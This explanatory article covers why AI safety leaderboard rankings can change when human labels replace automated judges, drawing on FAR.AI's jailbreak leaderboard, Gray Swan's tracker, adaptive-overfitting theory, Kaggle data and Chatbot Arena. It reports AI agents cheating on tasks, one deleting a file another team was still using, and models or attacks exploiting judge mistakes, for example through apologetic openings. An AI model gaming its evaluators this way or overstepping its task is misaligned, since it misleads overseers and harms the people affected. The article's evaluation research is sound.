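# Why safety rankings change when human judgment replaces automated scoring

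## What a safety leaderboard measures and how its order can reverse

A safety leaderboard is a public ranking of AI systems by how they behave on tests of harm. Most rank models, but others rank the attacks that get harmful answers from a model or the defences that developers build around one. Each ranking is based on a safety evaluation, which Anthropic describes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its capabilities.

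Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards to release with it. It warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Most public safety data still comes from developers, as Faisal notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), but outside organisations now publish their own rankings and hope that buyers and governments will use them.

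People read only a small part of the output behind a safety ranking. A single test can produce many thousands of answers, and having people read them all costs too much, so testers use an automated scorer, which is any program that labels or grades outputs without a person. The standard for checking the scorer is the human label, a person's verdict on one output under a written rubric. People sometimes disagree with each other, but the scorer is still supposed to reproduce their verdicts. A rank reversal occurs when automated scores put two systems in one order and human labels put them in the opposite order.

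### From prompt to rank

Suppose a tester wants to know how well several models resist requests for help with a cyberattack. The tester writes a set of harmful requests and may wrap each one in a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Each model answers every prompt, and a scorer either labels each answer "harmful" or "harmless" or gives it a number, which the tester converts to a label using a threshold. The tester then calculates the share of each model's answers that were judged harmful and ranks the models by that share. When the prompts contain jailbreaks, this share is called the attack success rate. Careful averaging can't correct the scorer's wrong verdicts.

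The crudest scorer is a keyword rule that counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that". The labelling instructions for *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) show why this fails in both directions. An answer may open with an apology and then give the dangerous details, or open with "Sure, here's how" and give nothing of use. Early work on toxic text relied on trained classifiers, which do better because they learn from labelled examples instead of a list of phrases.

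Most current safety testing uses a judge, an automated scorer that is itself a language model. Some judges are fine-tuned for the task, such as Llama Guard and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Others are general-purpose models given the criteria in a prompt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges against human labels, calls language-model judges the de facto standard and attributes the shift to the prohibitive cost of human evaluation.

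### Two leaderboards of 2026

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. It ranks models by how much FAR.AI estimates an attacker would spend to find one "universal" jailbreak using FAR.AI's own tools. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, reports estimated costs of $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one, if any exists, would cost more than $14,000.

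Those prices depend on a long chain of automated verdicts. Timm and colleagues built 1,500 attacks from 67 building blocks. They combined the blocks at random for 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks a system to test it) chose the combinations for the other 500. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the domain's full set of 72. Three evaluators, all running on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, judged success. One rated how far the answer complied with the request, another how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and the third how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the list.

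FAR.AI is unusually open about its evaluators' accuracy. Its red team labelled 600 answers by hand, and the evaluators agreed with the adjudicated labels on 89.0% of them. They flagged 2.3% of the answers labelled harmless and missed 23.6% of those labelled jailbreaks. However, the answers came from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Only Gemini is also in the four-model headline ranking, so this check did not cover the other three ranked models.

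The security startup Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026. The tracker covers 78 models and has 17 benchmarks, each with its own ranking, but no overall ranking. The score for chemical and biological misuse is the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. The score for "reward hacking" is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports that the newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A change of order between two benchmarks is not a rank reversal in the sense used here, because the benchmarks measure different behaviour.

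Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker's front page states what each score counts but not who or what does the scoring, and refers readers to a separate methodology page. The scorer matters a good deal for the cheating score, because a person or an automated system has to decide whether an action was cheating or clumsiness. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

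### Three parts of a score

An observed score is the sum of three quantities:

observed score = human-judged rate + sampling error + scorer error

The human-judged rate is the share of outputs that people would call harmful across all the prompts the test represents. Sampling error is the part of the score that comes from which prompts happened to be in the test set. Scorer error is the difference between the scorer's average verdict and the average human verdict on the same outputs.

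Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of all prompts of some kind. On a test of 200 such prompts, people find 24 harmful answers, or 12%, so sampling error has added two percentage points. The automated scorer flags 36 answers, so the leaderboard reports 18%, with scorer error adding the other six points.

Adding prompts reduces only the sampling error. For this model, it is typically about 2.1 percentage points with 200 prompts and about 0.2 with 20,000. The scorer error settles near six points because the scorer keeps making the same mistakes on new outputs.

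Confidence intervals on a leaderboard normally cover only sampling error, because they are calculated as if the scorer's verdicts were all correct. Faisal reports a 4.1% cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is wide enough to leave its rank among nearby models uncertain. If a scorer regularly mistook one model's harmless habit for cheating, that model's whole interval would move up but look just as precise.

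### When the order survives

How much a scorer flags depends on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags; each of these is a false positive, an output that the scorer calls harmful and the human label calls harmless. If p is the human-judged harmful rate, then on average

flagged rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

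The first term counts harmful outputs that the scorer caught, and the second counts harmless outputs that it flagged by mistake.

Now suppose that the scorer has the same TPR and the same FPR on every system. Subtracting one system's flagged rate from another's gives

difference in flagged rates = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in human-judged rates)

When TPR is larger than FPR, the differences in flagged and true rates have the same sign, so the expected order matches the human order even if the scorer is poor. For example, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 15%, models with true rates of 10% and 15% get flagged rates of 22.5% and 26.25%. Both flagged rates are far too high, but their order is correct. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.75, so sampling error can more easily change the order in a small test.

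A reversal requires either an unlucky choice of test items or a scorer whose errors differ between the systems. For example, one model may refuse in a single line while another explains at length why the request is dangerous and names chemicals, and a judge may score the long refusal as compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes more generally that a judge validated on one model's outputs can do worse on another's, and that a model may appear robust because the judge fails to flag its style of response.

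In a hypothetical comparison of two models, a scorer catches 90% of the harmful outputs from each. Model A's outputs are harmful 10% of the time and Model B's 15%, but the scorer wrongly flags 15% of Model A's harmless outputs and only 2% of Model B's.

| Per 1,000 prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful by human label | 100 | 150 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 135 |
| Harmless but flagged | 135 | 17 |
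| Total flagged | 225 | 152 |
| Automated score | 22.5% | 15.2% |

The automated ranking puts B first, but people would put A first. This reversal shows only in the judge precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also call harmful, which is 40% for A and 89% for B. A smaller gap between the false positive rates (FPRs) could also reverse the order. With B unchanged, the order flips once A's FPR passes about 7%. Missed harmful outputs can reverse it too. If the FPR were 2% for both models, B would still rank first in the automated ranking if the scorer caught fewer than about 61% of B's harmful outputs.

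A larger test makes the wrong order more likely. The wrong order appears about 83% of the time with 50 prompts per model and about 97% of the time with 200, and it is almost certain with 2,000.

FAR.AI defends its ranking by appealing to the shared-error condition. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the high miss rate but argue that error rates are similar enough across models for relative comparisons to hold. By their figures, the evaluators missed similar shares of real jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The argument seems right for the broad result. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini and none for the other two models, and the scorer's error rates would have to differ greatly across models to produce that gap if the models were equally vulnerable.

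The order of Grok and Gemini is less secure because FAR.AI counts attacks that pass a threshold rather than comparing averages. If the overall error rates held for every attack, the formula implies that an attack would need to succeed on about 98% of requests by human label for the evaluators to score it at 75%. Near such a high threshold, changing the miss rate by a percentage point or two could change how many attacks qualify. The true figure is probably lower. In biology, the evaluators missed 33% of real jailbreaks, which by the same reasoning should keep nearly every attack below the threshold. Yet FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 in that domain, presumably because the miss rate varies from attack to attack. Timm and colleagues also balanced two thirds of their labelled sample between answers the evaluators had flagged and answers they had not, so the measured rates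 may not match those in an ordinary run.

### How tuning widens the gap

So far, this section has assumed that nobody built the systems with the score in mind. In practice, developers and attackers use scores to choose among versions, and that selection can go wrong in two ways.

One way to improve a model's score without making it safer is to fit the test items. A developer might test 100 versions of a model on the same 200 prompts and keep the best. If every version is harmful exactly 10% of the time and they fail independently, the winner will score around 5% by luck alone. On 200 new prompts, it will go back to about 10%. FAR.AI's funnel has a mild form of this problem on the attacker's side, because 32 of the 72 requests in each domain's final test had already been used to pick the survivors. The effect is probably small, since the other 40 were new and the final bar was higher.

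An attack can also get a higher score by benefiting from the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. An attack that tries once per request will have a success rate of 2%. One that tries 100 times and keeps the answer the judge rates most harmful will have a success rate of about 87%, if the judge's mistakes are independent across tries. Two attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* can benefit from such mistakes, although neither is designed to fool the judge. Best-of-N works much like the example, with up to 10,000 tries per request. GCG-REINFORCE uses the judge's verdicts to guide its search for a better attack, which can lead it toward the kinds of answers the judge wrongly flags.

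Defenders can also exploit the judge's mistakes, by training a model until the judge stops flagging its answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, so a model could learn to apologise well before it learned to be safe. Scorer overfitting is a gain in score that comes from the scorer's mistakes rather than from a change in how safe or harmful people would judge the answers to be. Testing on new prompts does not expose it. The attack on the harmless model would also score 87% on new requests, even though a person would find nothing harmful in the answers scored as successes.

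## What theory says about repeated scoring on a fixed test set

Adaptive data analysis is the branch of statistics that studies what happens when analysts choose each new analysis after seeing earlier results on the same data. A leaderboard with a fixed test set is a standard example, because developers submit a system, see its score, change the system and submit again. This reuse can make sampling error far larger than the usual formulas predict, because developers end up fitting the system to the particular items in the test.

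Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and four other computer scientists began the formal study of the problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Much of the later work concerns contests on platforms such as Kaggle, where a submission is often a list of yes-or-no answers and the score is the share that are right. The error bounds from this work also apply to a safety test if the score is the share of a model's answers that the scorer labels harmless. Below, n is the number of test items and k is the number of submissions. A system's long-run score is what it would get from the same scorer on an unlimited supply of similar items.

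### Systems chosen in advance

Suppose that developers finish all k systems before anyone sees a score. Each score is an average of n verdicts, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays far from its long-run value. Adding up the risk over all k systems gives

chance that some score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Solving for ε shows that the worst error among the k scores grows like √(log k / n), so it increases slowly as more systems are scored. With 400 items and 100 systems, there is a 95% chance that every score lies within 10.2 percentage points of its long-run value. With 10,000 systems, the margin widens to 12.7 points. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proves that no method of estimating the best system's score can beat this rate in the worst case.

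That margin covers every system on the board, but readers mostly look at the top score, which selection alone inflates, as it did for the developer who kept the best of 100 versions. If 100 systems with a long-run score of 50% are each tested on 400 items, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader scores about 56.3%, which is 6.3 points above its long-run score. With 10,000 items, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points and the inflation to about 1.25. Real systems often fail on the same items, which makes their scores less independent and the inflation smaller.

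Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this inflation the winner's curse and simulate its effect on a ranking of two equally good systems tested on 500 items. Each system had several configurations, such as different prompts, and the leaderboard showed only its best score. System B always had three configurations. Increasing System A's from three to 50 raised the average inflation in its reported score from 1.5 to 4.0 points, and raised its chance of ranking first from 48% to 94%. A ranking by best score therefore partly reflects how many configurations each developer tried.

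### When each submission depends on earlier scores

The formula above no longer applies once developers use scores to design the next system, because it covers only systems chosen without knowledge of the test items. Counting the systems a developer might submit shows how much larger the error can get. Suppose each score reveals only whether the system did better or worse than chance. After k scores, the developer has seen one of 2^k possible sequences, and each sequence could lead to a different next system. A guarantee has to cover all of these systems, so 2^k replaces k in the formula. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the possible error grows like √(k/n).

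Blum and Hardt describe an attack that achieves this rate. It needs no knowledge of the subject of the contest:

1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept lists.
4. Submit the resulting list.

With 400 questions, about half the random lists pass the second step. They pass by luck, but on average they do answer about 52% of these particular questions correctly. One such list is almost useless, while a majority vote of fifty is a much better guide because their mistakes are independent and many cancel out. With 100 random submissions, about 50 pass, and their vote scores about 61%.

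The table compares the attack with simply keeping the best random list. The figures come from a normal approximation for a test of 400 questions.

| Random submissions | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 61% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 58% | 87% | 50% |

Only the final submission in this attack depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves the growth rate in full. A fixed share of random lists will beat chance by an amount of order 1/√n, and a majority vote over a number of lists proportional to k multiplies that advantage by about √k, which gives a total advantage of order √(k/n).

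Blum and Hardt also ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score became more misleading with more submissions, while performance on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. At the time, Kaggle's main protections were limiting how often people could submit and rounding the published scores. Rounding to five decimal places did not stop the attack, which works as long as published scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

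An analyst can overfit in the same way without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of 10,000 more, kept back for testing. Each example had 10,000 attributes, all random noise. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, though no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new data. The holdout was no longer an independent test because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes, a step that looks like good practice. Dwork and colleagues point out that two common precautions, cross-validation and the bootstrap, would not have helped, since both would still use the same data to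 choose the attributes and test the result.

A safety team could do much the same by trying hundreds of small changes to a model's instructions, then releasing together all the ones that raised the test score. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) used records from more than a hundred Kaggle competitions to examine whether contest entrants come close to the worst case.

Hardt also cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient scoring algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions using a test set of n examples. The two best-known remedies avoid this limit by answering fewer questions.

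### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt observed that a leaderboard does not need an accurate score for every submission. It needs one only for the best system so far, an idea that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle. Their algorithm, the Ladder, has one setting, a step size chosen by the organiser:

1. Score the new submission on the test set.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
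3. Otherwise, show the old best score again and reveal nothing else.

Suppose an organiser uses a 5-point step against the random lists above, with 400 questions, and the first list scores 50%. Each later list has about a 2% chance of scoring above 55%, so one of the first hundred will probably do so and raise the published score to 55%. After that, a list has to exceed 60%, which a random list does less than once in 20,000 tries. The attacker therefore has one lucky list and almost nothing to combine in a vote. The leader's score is still 5 points too high, because the Ladder protects against repeated use of scores but not against luck.

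With high probability, the published score stays within an amount of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best long-run score among all submissions so far. This bound holds however the developer uses the feedback, and it depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. The proof again works by counting possible histories. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a step of η the published score can improve only about 1/η times. The timing and values of those improvements determine everything the developer saw, so there are far fewer than 2^k possible histories, and the error from adaptive reuse is about √(1/(ηn)), ignoring logarithms. Rounding and withheld improvements add an error of about η. Setting the two errors equal gives a step of about n^(−1/3).

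This guarantee is weak for a small test. With all constants included, the bound for 400 items, 100 submissions and a 5-point step is more than 50 points, which is too large to be useful. The algorithm does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt also designed a version without a step size, in which a new system must beat the old best by at least one standard error of the difference between them. Against a majority-vote attack adapted to exploit it, this version's error was no larger than expected from picking the best of k random lists. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the algorithm changed only a few places in the top ten.

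Hardt later found a stronger version of the attack on the Ladder. An attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions can deliberately get them wrong at first, then correct a few at a time. Each submission can then improve enough to clear the step, so the attacker keeps getting feedback. Hardt proves that no algorithm that publishes something close to the raw score can make its worst-case error shrink faster than about n^(−1/3). Adding random noise to both the comparison and the published score improves the rate to about n^(−0.4). For 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the error from 4.6 points to 2.5. In Hardt's simulations, most of the attack's advantage disappeared when the noise was about three times the score's own standard deviation. On a 400-item test, that would mean 7.5 points of noise, which would make the leaderboard too imprecise to separate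 most systems.

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found a more practical weakness in small tests. Each time the Ladder publishes an improvement, it reveals that the latest change helped on the test items. They simulated a contest with 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome and 120 samples, divided about equally among training, the public leaderboard and final scoring. The attacker first submits 1,000 models with one feature each and notes which was the last to change the published score. The attacker then includes that model's feature in every model of the next round, adds one of the remaining features to each, and repeats the process. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the attacker's error on the public leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. The expected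 error on the final data was still close to 1.

The attack also worked on brain-scan data from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study, after Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled the outcomes to remove any real relationship. Overfitting grew with each round, though a stricter requirement for publishing an improvement reduced it. Their fix, LadderBoot, makes it harder to tell which features helped by publishing an average over randomly resampled versions of the test set instead of the actual score. The attack needs unlimited submissions, so capping them would also stop it. Still, the simulation's public leaderboard had about 40 items, not far below the 72 requests per domain in FAR.AI's full test.

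### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues took a different approach, which lets an analyst ask about any system and not only about a new leader. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, requires two sets of data. The analyst can study the training set freely but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm, which handles each query as follows:

1. Calculate the system's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
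2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, return the training score.
4. If it is above, return the holdout score with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget of corrections.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

If a system has not overfitted, the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree; otherwise, noise hides the contribution of any single holdout item. This method applies differential privacy, a mathematical standard originally meant to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm meets the standard if changing one record barely affects the probability of any output. An analyst who sees only such outputs can't learn enough about individual test items to fit a system to them.

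Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the system's long-run score until the analyst has overfitted more times than the budget B allows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of holdout items needed grows like √B/τ². It depends on the total number of queries m only through log m, so an analyst who rarely overfits can make a very large number of queries.

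In the experiment with 10,000 noise attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second version, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The settings were looser than the theorem requires, so these results show that the method can work in practice but don't confirm its guarantee.

A safety tester could apply this method by releasing one set of prompts and keeping a similar set private. Developers would tune on the public prompts, and the tester would use the private ones to confirm or correct their scores. The private set would allow only a limited number of corrections, so the tester would eventually have to write new prompts.

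### Correcting the score after tuning

Developers increasingly search for better prompts or configurations with software that may test hundreds before settling on one. Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN to report a score after such a search. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and sets aside a pool of items that the search never used. SIREN then splits the pool at random into two halves. It gives more weight to candidates that score better on one half, then applies those weights to the scores on the other half. Because the two halves contain different items, a candidate's luck on the items that set its weight doesn't count toward the reported score. SIREN repeats this over ten splits and averages the results.

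To compute the confidence interval, SIREN randomly reweights the test items many times. Zhang and colleagues prove that the intervals are valid for large samples, given the frozen shortlist and the weighting rule. This requires the rule's weights to change smoothly with the scores. In a simulation where the method simply picked the top candidate, nominal 95% intervals contained the right value only 89.8% of the time when two candidates were nearly tied.

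The clearest evidence for SIREN is the simulation with two identical systems. SIREN's estimates were off by at most 0.3 points on average, compared with up to 4.0 points for the best raw score. SIREN also never produced a false winner, although this was easier because a system counted as SIREN's winner only when the two confidence intervals did not overlap.

The results on real models probably overstate how inflated the best raw score is. Zhang and colleagues tuned 11 models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge, using two search methods and four budgets. They report that the best raw score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. But they measured both against the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule. With the setting they used, a candidate that scores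 40% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference value is close to a plain average over the shortlist. Much of the reported inflation is therefore likely to be the real difference between the best candidate and a typical one.

Zhang and colleagues also used fresh data to check each method against the quantity it was meant to estimate. The best raw score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. The winner's curse was therefore small in this setting, where the search had used separate items and only the final choice from the shortlist could inflate the score. SIREN's guarantee does not cover a developer who sees the result and resumes the search.

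### Adding scorer error to the example

These guarantees all concern the long-run score, because the theory assumes that each item's score is what we want to measure. That assumption is reasonable for a contest with known answers, but on a safety leaderboard the long-run score still includes scorer error.

If people would call 50% of each system's answers harmless but the automated scorer accepts 55%, the leader among the 100 identical systems would now score about 61.2% on 400 items. Selection accounts for 6.2 of the 11.2 points above the human-judged rate, and scorer error accounts for the other 5. On 10,000 items, the leader would score about 56.2%, because the selection effect shrinks to 1.2 points while the scorer error stays at 5. A perfect correction for selection and adaptive reuse would lower the score only to 55%.

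None of the three remedies would detect the remaining error. The Ladder would report any gain larger than its step, including one caused by the scorer's mistakes. Thresholdout compares training and holdout scores, which would agree because the same scorer had produced both. SIREN's two halves would share the error for the same reason.

Because every system shares this error, the expected order does not change. Suppose instead that the scorer misreads the style of only ten of the 100 systems, so that their long-run score is 55% and the other 90 stay at 50%. People would still rate all 100 as equally safe. With 400 items, one of the ten comes first more than nine times in ten. With 10,000 items, one of the ten almost always comes first, with a score of about 55.8%. Choosing by score then selects for scorer error, which is also the danger in training a model against a judge.

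## How much entrants have overfitted real leaderboards

Most leaderboard entrants are trying to solve the task, although a determined attacker can in theory get a high score without learning anything about it. In the largest set of contest records, which comes from Kaggle, entrants' leaderboard scores have mostly been close to what they would get on new items.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

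Kaggle splits a contest's test items at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit answers to every item without knowing which part it belongs to. During the contest they see only their public score, which they can use to improve their next submission. Kaggle reveals the private scores after the deadline and uses them to pick the winner. Because entrants couldn't tune to the private scores, the gap between their public and private scores gives an estimate of how much they overfitted the public items.

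Roelofs and colleagues measured this gap in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, plotting private against public accuracy for every submission. Widespread overfitting would make public scores keep rising while private scores stalled, but the two rose together in 33 of the 34 contests. They then plotted only the top 10% of submissions by public score, which had probably adapted most to the public items. In the four contests with the most submissions, the largest systematic gap in this group was about one percentage point.

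Their last test gave more evidence of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of the items would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. In three of the four largest contests, large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first, as one would expect if entrants were adapting to the test. But one of these contests had nearly 200,000 test items, enough to make even a tiny gap statistically significant. The calculation also assumes a separate random split for each submission, although all the submissions to a contest shared one. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that some contests had mild overfitting, but not enough to substantially change which submissions were among the best.

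In 29 of the 34 contests, the average gap was within about two points in either direction. The remaining five had other problems. One had a split that was not properly random, three had a public or private part of roughly 200 items or fewer, and one had about 4,000 items that were all brain recordings from the same seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive reuse.

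Entrants in a speech-recognition contest were far from the worst case. They made 24,263 submissions, and the public score depended on only 3,171 items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, the majority-vote attack could use that many random submissions to score about 94%. The contest's top submissions, however, tended to be slightly more accurate on the private items than on the public ones.

These results are about scores, and rankings can be much less stable. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis because, when many entrants are nearly tied, a little noise can move them many places even if nobody has overfitted.

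Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, extended the comparison to later contests and other kinds of task. For each contest, they averaged the absolute differences between participants' public and private scores, then divided that average by the range of public scores. The result was usually between 5% and 10%. If public scores ran from 50% to 90%, that would mean an average gap of two to four percentage points.

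This result is not directly comparable with the earlier one, though it looks worse. Good and bad luck cancel out in the earlier averages, but both add to the average absolute difference. With 1,000 items in each part and accuracy near 80%, luck alone would produce an average difference of about 1.4 points, or 3.6% of that 40-point range. A single terrible submission can also widen the range and so shrink the percentage. The newer figures are therefore poor evidence on whether overfitting has grown since 2019.

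The largest gaps that Bönisch and Losaria describe have more to do with changing conditions than with overfitting. In a contest to forecast Walmart sales, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores. They expected sales to rise in June, as in previous years. Sales did not follow that pattern in June 2016, and some teams that had avoided the multiplier climbed between 1,000 and 5,000 places. More test items from the public period would not have exposed the mistake, because the multiplier would have helped on those too.

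### Why reuse did so little damage

Roelofs and colleagues did not test why overfitting was so limited, but they cite theoretical work that suggests several reasons. Mania and others studied the similarity between models. If most submissions get the same items right and wrong, a thousand of them are far less likely to include a high score due to luck than a thousand independent guesses are. Feldman and others studied tasks with many possible answers. Learning that a guess among 1,000 categories is wrong reveals almost nothing about the right answer, whereas on a yes-or-no question it reveals the answer itself. Zrnic and Hardt modelled analysts who rely mainly on recent results and so can't exploit their whole history of scores, as the majority-vote attack does.

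Kaggle's rules probably help as well, because prizes depend on the private score and entrants who overfit the public items hurt their own chances. Entrants seem well aware of this. When Bönisch and Losaria sorted forum discussions from prize contests by topic, the leading topic was how to evaluate models, with frequent mentions of cross-validation and of the public and private leaderboards.

### Smaller tests

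The organisers of ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles that people find easy and AI systems have found hard, had more reason to worry. Their original private test had only 100 tasks and had not changed since 2019. After the 2024 contest, they saw "some risk of overfitting" from roughly 10,000 submission attempts. If 10,000 independent systems each had a long-run score of 50%, the highest score on 100 tasks would be about 69% by luck.

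Real submissions are much more alike than that, and the format gives some protection. Each answer is a whole grid of coloured cells, so a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about the right one. The organisers described a risk but did not measure any overfitting, though they did change the design. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), their technical report on the next contest, describes one set of 120 tasks for scores during the contest and another 120 for the final scores.

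The MS MARCO document-ranking leaderboard, which ranks search systems by how well they order web documents for a set of queries, allows a noisy comparison of public and private results. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, compared results on the 5,793 queries used for the public ranking with results on 45 private queries that every system had answered but that did not count toward the ranking. They resampled each set of queries 1,000 times to see how stable the ranking was. On the public queries, the top system came first in 91% of the samples and never fell below third. On the private queries, which had the same kind of labels, its average position was third or fourth, depending on the metric.

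That drop could indicate overfitting, but 45 queries are too few to tell. Craswell and colleagues doubted that it did, because the top system came from an institution that had made only two submissions, while the most active institution had made 12. The rules also limited each group to two submissions a month. The researchers were more concerned that groups could overfit collectively, by sharing code and building on whatever had scored well on the same queries.

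They also scored the 45 private queries with a second set of labels. The original set had roughly one document marked relevant per query, whereas the new set had many documents graded on a four-point scale. The top system fell further, to fifth or sixth. The queries were the same, so this second drop came from the labels. Some competing systems may have trained on earlier labels of the new kind, which would have given them an advantage.

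### A leaderboard scored by human votes

Chatbot Arena has neither fixed questions nor fixed answers. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

chance that model A beats model B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A lead of 100 points on the Arena's scale means winning about 64% of votes. New prompts and new voters arrive every day, which should make the leaderboard hard to overfit.

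*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that large developers found ways to overfit Chatbot Arena. The researchers analysed 2 million votes and found that some developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. The count is approximate because they identified each version's developer by asking the model who had made it. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

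Entrants can gain by submitting several versions of a model and keeping the best score, even when the versions are identical. To test this, researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. But a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. With intervals of about 20 points either way, the average gain would be around 6 points.

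The two sides disagree much more about the gain from testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain, but their text reports it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These can't both be right, since more versions should produce a higher maximum. The operators object in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. They say the gain from luck scales as √(log M / n) for M versions with n votes each, the same rate as for systems chosen in advance on a fixed test. Their own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

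A rough calculation supports the operators. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. This advantage also fades as new votes come in. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

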